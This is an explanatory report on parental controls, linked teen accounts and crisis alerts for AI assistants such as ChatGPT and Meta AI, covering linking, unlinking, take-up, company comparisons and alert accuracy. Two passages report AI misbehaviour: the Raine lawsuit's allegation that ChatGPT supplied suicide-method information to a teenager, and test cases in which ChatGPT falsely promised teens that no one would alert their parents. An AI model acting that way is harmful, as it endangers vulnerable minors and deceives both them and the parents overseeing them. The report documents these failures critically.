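# Parental controls and linked teen accounts for AI assistants

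## What linked teen accounts are and why they appeared

A linked teen account is a teenager's own account on an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that is connected to a parent's account so the parent can manage some of its settings. The settings, schedules, reports and alerts that a parent gets through this link are called parental controls. OpenAI introduced linked teen accounts on 29 September 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since extended the family supervision tools in its apps to cover its assistant, Meta AI.

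A mother and her 14-year-old son can link their ChatGPT accounts if one sends an invitation and the other accepts it. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) lists the settings she can then change on his account. She can set quiet hours when he cannot use ChatGPT. She can turn off voice mode, image generation, or memory (the notes ChatGPT keeps about him between conversations), and she can keep his conversations from being used to train future models. A filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay turns on automatically, and only she can turn it off. If his messages suggest that he may be thinking of harming himself, and a trained reviewer working for OpenAI sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts her by email, text message and push notification, unless she has opted out.

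Parents cannot read a linked teen's chats, according to Axios' launch-day report, *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*. The teen can also end the link at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent. The link needs the teen's consent both to begin and to continue, which makes it closer to an agreement between two account holders than to the PIN on a games console. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, told Axios that the company "wanted to balance teen privacy" with giving parents enough to act on and to start a conversation.

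### Defaults, controls and age checks

Parental controls are only one part of what protects teenagers on ChatGPT, and they are optional. OpenAI also applies teen defaults, a set of protections for every account it treats as under 18, whether or not a parent has linked to it. It decides which accounts to treat as under 18 through age checks, which don't involve parents.

If the mother had never sent her invitation, her son would still be placed in ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's set of defaults and features for ages 13 to 17, because he gave his true age. OpenAI automatically places anyone there who states an age in that range or whom its system estimates to be under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). He would have the content filter, break reminders and study tools. But according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an outside test from autumn 2026, his mother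 would get no alerts, and he would have to set any quiet hours or study hours himself. During study hours, new conversations start in study mode, which gives hints before answers.

Now suppose that he had registered as a 19-year-old. He would get the adult version of ChatGPT unless age prediction identified him as under 18. Age prediction is software that estimates whether a user is under 18 from behaviour and account data, such as conversation topics and hours of use. It can be wrong about adults too, so OpenAI lets adults misclassified as minors correct the error through age verification, which means proving their age with a document, a face scan or another check. New users do not have to do this. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, reported that OpenAI does not verify users' ages, and Common Sense Media's testers never had to prove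 theirs.

OpenAI caused part of the confusion, because in September 2025 linking a parent's and teenager's accounts did turn on the extra content filter by default. OpenAI called parental controls "the most effective way" for parents to get a teenager into the age-appropriate version until age prediction was ready. In January 2026 the company said it would start placing young users in that version automatically. By August Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, was telling Ortutay that the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls." A parent who remembers only the first announcement will think the filtering still depends on the link. The link still adds alerts and lets the parent set the schedule and turn features on or off.

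Meta also has defaults, parental controls and age checks, but its names for them can mislead. Its "Teen Accounts" apply protections by default, and a teenager can have one without a linked parent. Parents get controls by turning on supervision. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described the new parental controls for AI as an addition to the default protections. They also said that Meta uses AI to place suspected teenagers under those protections even when they claim to be adults.

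### From the Raine lawsuit to ChatGPT for Teens

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding in it about his anxiety by late autumn, and received information from it about suicide methods from January 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted their allegation that the chatbot drew him deeper into hopelessness, whereas a trusted person might have urged him to get help.

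According to the parents' complaint, their son had been writing about suicide for months while they "remained unaware of the danger until it was too late." They asked the court for damages and for orders that would require OpenAI, among other things, to verify users' ages, obtain parental consent and provide parental controls for every minor, and alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. They also asked for an independent monitor to audit compliance every quarter.

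On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that within the next month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's (aged 13 or over) by email invitation. They would also be able to disable features including memory and chat history, and receive a notification when the system detected acute distress. Age-appropriate behaviour rules would be on by default. OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September, 34 days after the Raines filed their lawsuit. It delivered most of what it had promised, but the launch post does not list chat history among the features parents could switch off.

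The lawsuit prompted OpenAI to at least work faster on the controls, since the company published a deadline seven days after the filing. Axios also presented the launch as a response to pressure from families who blamed ChatGPT for deaths. OpenAI wrote that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year, and nothing in the public chronology contradicts that.

The controls also fell well short of what the Raines had asked for. They wanted reports to parents to be mandatory and to cover every minor. OpenAI's alerts reach only parents who have linked accounts with their teenager, depend on a reviewer's judgement of how acute the distress is, and stop if the teenager unlinks. OpenAI's policy requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media found that the sign-up process doesn't check for it.

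Before the launch, OpenAI took advice from the attorneys general of California and Delaware and from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families. Robbie Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programmes, called the controls "a good starting point" and said that they work best alongside family rules and continuing conversation. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT high risk for teenagers in October 2025, and a year later its Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The organisation's test results deserve some weight because it had welcomed the idea of the controls before trying them.

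Meta followed on 17 October 2025 with controls that addressed a different concern. Besides its general assistant, it offers AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personalities. Mosseri and Wang announced that parents would be able to turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with these characters or block particular ones, but the assistant would stay on. Parents would also be able to see the topics the teenager raised with the characters and the assistant. The new tools they listed did not include a crisis alert.

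On 23 January 2026, before parents had received the switches for turning off its characters, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the existing characters worldwide in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The suspension covered anyone whose account listed a teenage birthday and anyone whom age prediction classified as a teenager. Both Meta and OpenAI were moving that month from protections that parents turn on to protections that the company applies.

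In April 2026, Meta introduced a feature called insights, which shows parents the topics their teenager has raised with its AI assistant, but not the messages. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) announced it for supervising parents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to follow within weeks. The American Bazaar (2026) reported broad categories such as School, Entertainment, and Health and Wellbeing, each of which opens into narrower ones. A parent might learn that their daughter had asked about mental health, but not what she had asked. Teenagers can see the same topics, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. ChatGPT's parental controls had no equivalent feature when OpenAI launched them, so parents learned nothing about the content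 of conversations unless they received an alert.

OpenAI widened the alerts to tell a linked parent when it bans the teenager's account for violent activity, according to a 13 July 2026 update to the Swedish edition of its launch post, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). The company said it did not mean to include fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. On 18 August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which added alerts about eating disorders, study hours, and reminders that steer teenagers away from having homework done for them. Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort messages by type) and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Existing links between parents' and teenagers' accounts did not change.

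### How many teenagers use chatbots

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, is the best survey specifically of American teenagers. It covers 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents, and it ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. OpenAI launched its parental controls during the fieldwork. Of the teenagers surveyed, 64% said they use chatbots, including about three in ten who use them daily and 16% who use them several times a day or almost constantly. Use rises with age, from 57% of those aged 13 and 14 to 68% of those aged 15 to 17.

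Discussions of parental controls focus on ChatGPT because it is the only chatbot in Pew's survey that a majority of teens use. Pew found that 59% use ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini, 20% for Meta AI, and 9% for Character.ai, where users talk to invented personas.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute's first annual census, is newer and covers a wider age range. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States between 18 and 26 March 2026. Of these, 67% had used a chatbot: 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15, and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The census also found that 86% had had some contact with AI, but that figure includes the summaries that appear above search results, so it is of little use for measuring chatbot use.

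The two surveys are only weak evidence that AI use grew among teenagers over the winter, because they cover different age bands and the census showed children a definition of AI with examples before asking. The drop from Pew's 59% for ChatGPT to the census's 40% doesn't show a decline either. Pew asked who ever uses it, whereas the 40% are children who named it as the AI they use most often.

More than half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot of some kind, but linked teen accounts don't cover them. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, so OpenAI offers no account for the parent of a 10-year-old to link to.

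Much of teenagers' chatbot use is for schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), another Pew report, found that just over half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% have had emotional support from one. In the census, 37% of the children who use AI had at some time discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a child who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may not call that emotional support. On either figure, the conversations that safety alerts are meant to catch come from a minority of users, though a large one in absolute numbers.

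Parents often don't hear about their children's bad experiences with chatbots. In the Common Sense Media census, 44% of children said that no parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely. Among chatbot users, 17% had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's is meant to alert parents to some of these problems without the teenager having to speak first.

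It is uncertain whether the controls do what a parent who switches them on expects, so each feature needs checking. When Common Sense Media's testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no alert arrived, though OpenAI told them that alerts start working only about three hours after linking. Another question is what teenagers lose under these controls, since they may have written to a machine precisely because no one at home would read it.

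## How accounts are linked, and how many families do it

To link her ChatGPT account to her son's, the mother in the earlier example opens Settings, chooses Parental controls and then Add family member, and types in his email address or phone number. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* adds a step, a menu headed "This person is", where she picks "My child". ChatGPT then emails or texts him a link. If the link opens ChatGPT without an option to accept, he has to sign in on the web to the account with that address or number and accept there. Once he accepts, his name appears in her list of family members and she can change his settings.

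A teenager can also start the process himself. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, he follows similar steps to a parent: he chooses "Invite a parent", enters the parent's details and waits for them to accept. Afterwards he can see which settings are on or off but can't change the ones the parent manages. Whoever sent an invitation can cancel it if it went to the wrong address, and an invitation that nobody accepts eventually expires. The parent also needs a ChatGPT account, as Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* pointed out when the controls were new.

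One parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If a teenager's parents live apart, only one of them can manage the settings and receive safety alerts, and the other has to rely on someone passing the information on. The other parent can take over only after someone ends the existing link. Since the teenager has to accept any invitation, they have a large say in which parent is linked.

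### What a link proves about the adult

Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that when a parent asks to link accounts, "we perform several checks to confirm their identity." The checks can make linking take several hours, though it is often much faster. The representative said they are meant to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong parent or to someone with bad intentions.

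Those remarks don't explain what OpenAI checks. Its help page describes the other steps in detail but doesn't mention identity checks or ask the parent for a document. It is also unclear when the delay happens. The representative said it happens when the parent asks to link the accounts, but according to the help page, alerts may take up to a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked. Both could be true if ChatGPT shows two accounts as linked while the checks are still running, but OpenAI has not said so.

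Whatever the checks are, they don't establish that the adult is the teenager's parent. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers, including a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old, and linked each one to a parent account. The adults behind the parent accounts may well have been who they said they were, in which case an identity check would have passed them. Proving a family relationship would take a document such as a birth certificate or a school record, and OpenAI's published steps require neither. Only the person sending the invitation states the relationship, by picking it from a menu.

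This means the linked adult may not be a parent. A 15-year-old who wants to look supervised could ask a 19-year-old friend to accept the invitation. The friend would then get the alerts, and because each teenager can have only one linked adult, a real parent's invitation could not take effect until someone ended the first link. More worryingly, an adult could persuade a teenager to link accounts in order to gain some control over them. How often either happens is unknown. A link never lets the adult read the teenager's conversations, which limits the harm, but it would let a stranger switch off the sensitive-content filter and learn that the teenager was in distress.

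A link also doesn't prove that a parent agreed to the account. No one checks for a parent's permission at sign-up, and linking usually happens later, if at all. A girl could open an account in March, link it to her father's in September and unlink it in October, and the account would keep working throughout. None of the settings that OpenAI lists for parents closes the account, so a father who wants his daughter off ChatGPT altogether has to rely on quiet hours or his authority at home. Common Sense Media says that "parental control is not parental consent." The legal standard for consent is stricter still.

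### Who can end the link

Either the parent or the teenager can select "Unlink accounts" at any time. If the teenager does it, OpenAI tells the parent. Once the accounts are unlinked, the parent can't change the teenager's settings and gets no safety alerts. Some of the parent's earlier choices also lapse. For example, if the parent had switched off Health, the feature that connects ChatGPT to health data, the teenager can use it again after reconnecting their data sources. ChatGPT for Teens stays on because it doesn't depend on the link.

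The teenager who most needs an alert can prevent it. A girl who is planning to hurt herself and knows that her mother would be alerted can end the link first. Her mother will learn that the link has ended but not why, and she would get the same notice if her daughter wanted privacy for ordinary reasons. She can send a new invitation, but her daughter can ignore it. One of the open questions that Torney and Radesky, who both work on children's technology, raised about ChatGPT for Teens was how many families have linked accounts at all. They did not ask about unlinking, but it is directly relevant to that question.

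There are still good reasons to let teenagers unlink. Nothing proves that the linked adult is a parent, so if only the adult could end the link, a teenager who accepted the wrong person's invitation would be trapped. A teenager may also need protection from a real parent. And a compulsory link would be easy to escape, because it attaches to an account and not to a person. A teenager who couldn't unlink could open a second account or use ChatGPT without signing in. Nield notes in *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots* that anyone can use ChatGPT anonymously in a browser, though OpenAI says that it applies its under-18 limits there by default. A parent gets a notice when a teenager unlinks, but would get none if the teenager opened a second account or used ChatGPT signed out.

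Because of that notice, a teenager can't unlink secretly, and the parent may respond by asking about it or taking the phone away. In a family where the parent has ordinary authority, the right to unlink is therefore weaker than it appears. It matters most where the teenager fears losing privacy more than the parent's reaction, or where the parent sees the notice and does nothing. Whether the design is good depends on how many teenagers unlink and what happens next in those families, and OpenAI has released no figures on either.

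The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI notifies both people, removes the parental controls, stops the alerts and turns off the teen protections. Other settings stay the same until the account holder changes them. A student who turns 18 in the autumn of their last year at school therefore loses the link months before leaving home, and neither person can keep it active. The parent may be able to send a new invitation, but the account holder has to accept it.

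Parental controls end when OpenAI judges that the teen is an adult, and the company accepts that this can happen too early. On its help page, OpenAI directs users whose accounts have left the teen version too soon to age verification, which only the account holder can complete. A 16-year-old mistaken for an adult would therefore have to ask for the teen protections back, and many would see no reason to. A parent's best chance of catching the mistake is the message that the controls have ended.

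OpenAI offers adults a separate feature called Trusted Contact. Users aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can name one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. Young adults can choose a parent or a friend, but they do not have to name anyone. The contact gets no control over the account.

### Other companies' designs

Companies use three approaches. In ChatGPT's, the parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and either can end the link. In the second, a parent creates or manages the child's account, and the child can use the assistant only on the parent's terms. The third excludes teenagers. Nield's November 2026 comparison shows that the same company often uses one approach for younger children and another for teenagers.

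| Assistant | Minimum age | How a parent gets control | Can a 15-year-old use it with no parent linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 13 | Invitation from either side, accepted by the other | Yes |
| Meta AI | 13 | Supervision through Meta's Family Center | Yes |
| Gemini (Google) | 13, or younger on an account that an adult manages | Family Link | Yes |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 13 | Microsoft Family Safety | Yes |
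| Siri AI (Apple) | 13; younger children get only the older Siri | Family Sharing and Screen Time | Yes, in most US states |
| Grok (xAI) | 13 | No parent link described; a Kids Mode relies on users to declare that they are minors | Yes |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 18 | None | No |

As the last column shows, every assistant that admits teenagers makes a parent's involvement optional from the age of 13. The companies differ in what the parent gets if the teenager agrees to it. Microsoft lets parents turn Copilot on or off, set the times when it is available and disable features such as image generation and voice. Apple lets parents limit time in the Siri app and disable writing tools or image creation, if the teenager belongs to the Family Sharing group. Meta's supervision is optional for the teenager, as is ChatGPT's link.

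Google gives parents the firmest control over younger children's use. A child under 13 can use Gemini only through an account that an adult manages in Family Link, and the adult decides whether Gemini is available at all. That decision is the only control specific to Gemini, since the screen-time settings apply to all the child's apps together. Parents of ChatGPT users have close to a dozen settings, but their teenager can cancel all of them. Among the seven assistants that Nield compared, Gemini is the only one that gives the parent of a 10-year-old a current chatbot to supervise.

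Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so there are no teen accounts for parents to link to, and the company doesn't have to decide what parents should see. The rule helps families only if it keeps teenagers out, because parents have no controls if a teenager gets past the age limit.

Nield's seven services do not include Snapchat or Character.AI, which are both popular with teenagers. In Snapchat's Family Center, a teenager must accept a parent's invitation before their accounts are linked. In January 2024, Snap added a setting there that stops its chatbot, My AI, from replying to the teenager. Character.AI moved towards the adults-only model in November 2025, when it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters.

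Grok, from xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), is harder to classify because people can reach it through the social network X or through its own app. Its terms set a minimum age of 13, but Nield cites a Common Sense Media report that found its age checks ineffective. On 25 November 2026, X announced its own parental controls. According to ETV Bharat's *X Rolls Out Parental Controls For Teen Accounts* (2026), both parent and teenager must consent, an adult can supervise up to five teenagers, each teenager can have only one supervising adult, and supervision ends automatically at adulthood. Parents can set daily time limits, filter words, restrict sensitive media, require approval for new followers and decide who may send direct messages.

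ETV Bharat's account of these controls doesn't mention Grok. A daily limit on X might also restrict the Grok chatbot built into X, but it probably wouldn't affect the separate Grok app. Until xAI says otherwise, parents should not assume that supervising a teenager on X covers what the teenager does with Grok.

Each of these links works with only one company's products. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework, Gemini on a phone and Meta AI inside Instagram would need three separate links, each with its own menus and rules about who can end it. A parent who has set up one link may reasonably think no others are needed.

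### How many families have linked accounts

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of linked accounts. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed "how many parents and teens have signed up for linked accounts" among the facts that outsiders lacked. OpenAI can presumably count them, since it has published other figures on teenage use. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that nearly 1.2 million teenagers had used its interactive learning visuals in a single week and that fewer than 2% of teenage users had spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT. There also seem to be no public figures on how many families use linked accounts for Meta AI, Gemini or Copilot.

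The nearest evidence comes from social media, where companies have offered the same kind of link for longer and reported use has been low. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 31 January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's through Family Center. That is 2%, some 17 months after Snap introduced the feature. The day before the hearing, Naomi Nix reported in The Washington Post, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. The same people said that only a single-digit percentage of parents using supervision had changed any of their teenager's settings.

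If these rates held for ChatGPT, very few families would have linked accounts. Among 1,000 American teenagers, about 590 would use ChatGPT, according to the Pew survey from autumn 2025. About 12 of them would have a linked parent if take-up matched Snapchat's, and about 59 would if it reached 10%. The other 500 or more could write anything to ChatGPT without triggering an alert, however well the alert system worked.

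The share of families who link accounts could be higher or lower for ChatGPT than for Snapchat and Instagram. ChatGPT's alerts about suicide may be a stronger reason to link than anything Snapchat or Instagram offered at the time, and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave the controls far more publicity. But many parents already had Instagram accounts, whereas a parent who has never used ChatGPT would first have to sign up. Both social media figures are also more than two years old, and Nix's came early in the life of Instagram's supervision tools. They are good grounds for expecting a small minority of families to link, but we can't tell from them whether ChatGPT's rate is 2% or 15%.

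If OpenAI published the percentage of teenage accounts that are linked, the figure would depend on how the company counted. It could count every link ever made or only those still active, and it could divide by all the accounts it treats as under 18 or only by those whose owners gave a teenage birthday. The most useful figure would be the share of active teenage accounts that have a linked adult today, with a separate count of the links teenagers have ended.

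### Why families don't link, and who is left out

Torney and Radesky write that parental controls "don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them", a lesson they draw mainly from social media. They give no figures, and nobody seems to have surveyed parents about why they haven't linked a ChatGPT account. The reasons below come from the steps for linking accounts and from survey findings about teenagers.

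Many parents don't know that there is anything to supervise. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), a RAND researcher described a nationally representative survey from 2025 in which nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Nearly two-thirds of those had told no one. The researcher concluded that parents can't be expected to turn on protections for conversations they never learn about, and that OpenAI was right to apply its teen defaults automatically. Some of these young people were adults who had no need to tell their parents, but the argument holds for those under 18.

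Linking accounts also takes effort. Engadget's guide, which is favorable to the controls, warns that the settings can be tricky to find for someone who doesn't know ChatGPT. A parent has to create an account, find the menu, send the invitation, wait for the teenager to accept, and then make sense of options such as "Codex network access" and "Cloud browser", which govern how ChatGPT's agent for work tasks connects to the internet. This isn't difficult for a parent who uses ChatGPT at work, but it's a good deal harder for one who doesn't, or who reads the instructions in a second language.

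A teenager can also decline the invitation, and has little reason to accept it. Linking exposes them to quiet hours, disabled features and alerts. The main thing they could gain is a looser filter, because a parent may be able to turn off the reduction of sensitive content and the teenager can't. Those who accept are therefore likely to be teenagers who trust their parents or have little to hide, along with some who were given no choice at home. If so, linked accounts are a skewed sample of teenage users. Alerts are meant to help teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they can tell no one else, but those teenagers are among the least likely to agree to a link that would send alerts to their parents.

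Some families can't use the link even if everyone is willing. Children under 13 have no account to link, and teenagers who registered as adults have no teen account unless age prediction identifies them as minors. Separated parents have to choose which of them to link. A teenager in care may have a social worker, a foster parent and a birth parent who each have a claim to know, but only one of them can link to the teenager's ChatGPT account.

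## How a conversation becomes an alert to a parent

Suppose the 14-year-old boy from the earlier example has linked his account to his mother's, and he writes to ChatGPT that he has been thinking about killing himself. This is a crisis disclosure, a message in which a teenager reveals suicidal thoughts, self-harm, disordered eating or a similar danger. If OpenAI's system works as the company describes it, his mother gets a safety alert within about an hour. First, software must flag the conversation, a trained reviewer must judge it serious, and the alert must reach her. If any of these steps fails, she gets no alert, and neither she nor an outside tester can tell which one failed.

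### From the teenager's message to the parent's phone

OpenAI has published very little about the software. In *Introducing parental controls*, it wrote only that it had added protections to help ChatGPT recognise signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm. It didn't explain whether the software assesses each message separately or the conversation as a whole, or what confidence level triggers a flag. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky listed the delay before alerts and the number of missed alerts among the things outsiders didn't know. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released figures on either since.

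Lauren Jonas told Engadget that full-time OpenAI employees review all flagged content before a parent is alerted. The software might flag a joke about dying of embarrassment, but a reviewer should dismiss it. The threshold for an alert is meant to be high. OpenAI described it as "acute distress" in 2025 and now describes it as a "serious self-harm concern", but has not publicly defined either phrase.

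Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies on mental health and suicide agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians rated replies rather than the danger to the user, so the figure doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's reviewers, but the reviewers make a similar kind of judgement and have to make it quickly.

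If the reviewer decides to alert the mother, the message goes out by email, text or push notification, depending on the contact details and preferences she has given. "We will contact you as a parent in every way we can," Jonas said in a launch report that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. A parent who has given only an email address and turned off push notifications may still not see the alert until morning.

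OpenAI has shortened the time it says an alert will take. At launch, parents could expect an alert within hours of the software flagging a conversation, and OpenAI was working to cut the delay. By August 2026, Jonas was telling Engadget that the aim was to notify parents "within an hour of the prompt." In October, an OpenAI representative told Tech Times that the company had "committed" to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked. OpenAI gives no target on the help page that parents are most likely to read, and warns there that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

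An hour is fast for a process that includes human review, especially at night, but it is a long time for a teenager in immediate danger. OpenAI tells parents that alerts don't replace emergency services.

### What a parent learns from an alert

The alert names the type of concern and may add support resources. Common Sense Media published two alerts that its testers received in 2026. One said OpenAI had recently detected a prompt from the child that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". The other said the child had recently used ChatGPT to discuss behaviours that might be associated with disordered eating. In line with OpenAI's stated policy, neither included any of the teenager's words. Neither gave the time of the conversation.

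The alerts leave out when the teen wrote the message, which is a bigger problem than leaving out what the teen wrote. One alert in Common Sense Media's tests came three days after the first serious disclosure. A mother who reads that her son "recently" wrote something about suicide can't tell whether he wrote it ten minutes ago or last weekend, and she might respond very differently. Testers received two alerts after the August launch but no repeats when the conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating continued, so a week without another alert doesn't mean the danger has passed.

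When the controls were new, Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* reported that OpenAI would, on request, tell parents when the conversations took place, whether the teenager had explored a particular method of self-harm, and whether the teenager might be a risk to others. OpenAI's current help page says parents can contact support with questions about an alert, but it doesn't mention these details and rules out sharing the transcript. Common Sense Media recommends including the time of the conversation in the alert itself. This would reduce the teenager's privacy very little, and it is hard to see an argument against it.

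ChatGPT may promise teenagers on linked accounts a secrecy that OpenAI doesn't offer. On 17 September 2026, in a conversation on a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, ChatGPT said that it wouldn't contact the user's parents, even though alerts were on. BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* describes similar answers. The tester said they intended to harm themselves, then asked about alerts and was told, "No one is going to read this and contact your parents." BrightCanary sells software for monitoring children, so it has a reason to find fault, but Common Sense Media sells no such product and saw much the same thing. The most likely explanation is that the model writing the replies has no reliable information about the separate system that produces alerts.

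### Violence, eating disorders and emergency services

The two categories that OpenAI added in 2026, violence and disordered eating, work differently from each other.

OpenAI sends an alert about violence, the category added in July, only when it bans the teenager's account. OpenAI says its review process for bans may differ from the one for self-harm. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, the parent first sees a notice of an "important update" about the child's account. Clicking it opens a longer message explaining that OpenAI has deactivated the account under its policy on acts of violence. OpenAI developed the feature with Moonshot, a firm that monitors and counters online violence.

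Engadget connects the change to the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account without telling the authorities, and Sam Altman later apologised. The new alert would help in a similar case only if the user was a teenager whose account was linked to a parent's, and the parent acted on a message that described the problem in a few words.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was "adding" alerts about disordered eating. Common Sense Media found that they went live on 10 September and that OpenAI hadn't told parents when they began working. A parent who read the announcement and received no alert in the weeks that followed couldn't have known that the alerts weren't working yet. Trained reviewers check these alerts as they do those for self-harm. The alerts cover only ordinary chats, so a teenager who discusses purging in ChatGPT Work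 or Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for programming, won't trigger one.

Some serious dangers fall outside all three categories. A 15-year-old who hasn't slept for four days and hears voices urgently needs a doctor, but OpenAI's list doesn't include psychosis, mania, drug use or abuse at home. The representative who spoke to Tech Times gave suicide and eating disorders as examples and added "etc.", so reviewers may have more latitude than the help page suggests, but parents can only go by the help page.

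OpenAI has been vague about when it would contact emergency services. When it launched parental controls, it said it was still working this out, for instance for cases where it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Altman had been firmer in a blog post on 16 September 2025, about two weeks earlier. He wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. The current help page describes no such procedure and tells parents to call emergency services themselves. OpenAI may have difficulty calling for them, since a dispatcher needs an address and a ChatGPT account doesn't require one.

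### Why most flags are probably false alarms

If OpenAI's software flagged every message that mentions death, it would catch nearly every crisis, but reviewers would also have to read a large number of history essays and song lyrics. The trade-off is between sensitivity, which is the share of real crises that the system catches, and precision, which is the share of its alerts that concern a real crisis. Precision can be low even when the software is accurate, because very few teenagers are in crisis in any given week.

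The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 1,000,000 linked teenagers and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in crisis in a given week. The software catches 90% of those in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Reviewers then pass on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Teenagers in crisis | Teenagers not in crisis | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
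| All linked teenagers | 1,500 | 998,500 | – | – |
| Flagged by the software | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 90% |
| Alert sent after review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 81% |

Without reviewers, about seven in every eight alerts would be wrong. Parents would soon learn to ignore them, and thousands of teenagers a week would have to explain themselves over nothing. Reviewers screen out enough false alarms that most alerts are right, but they also dismiss 135 real crises that the software flagged. The software misses another 150, so the parents of 285 teenagers in crisis get no alert.

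The rate of false flags matters most because it applies to nearly a million people. If OpenAI set the software to flag only the clearest cases, it might wrongly flag 0.1% of teenagers who weren't in crisis and catch only 60% of those who were. After review, parents would get 810 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Almost every alert would be right, but no alert would go out for 690 teenagers in crisis. The system would look accurate to outsiders unless they tested it by writing as a teenager in crisis.

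In the first version of the example, reviewers would have to read 11,335 conversations a week. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,900 hours of work, or 47 people working full time, with enough of them on shift overnight to meet a one-hour target. In 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as a small team. If the team is still small, far fewer than a million teenagers are linked, the software flags much less than 1% of them, or reviewers spend much less than ten minutes on each conversation.

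The 0.15% in the example is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of users active in a given week who had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages, and OpenAI warned that it might change as its methods improved. It leaves out people who harm themselves without wanting to die, and people with eating disorders. The rate among teenagers could be higher. Linked teenagers are probably a skewed sample, so their rate could be higher or lower than that of teenagers overall. If the true figure were 0.3%, precision after review would rise from 71% to about 83%, even if the software and reviewers were no more accurate.

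OpenAI made the same point about rare events in a footnote to that post, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. In its launch post, it accepted that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but thought this better than staying silent.

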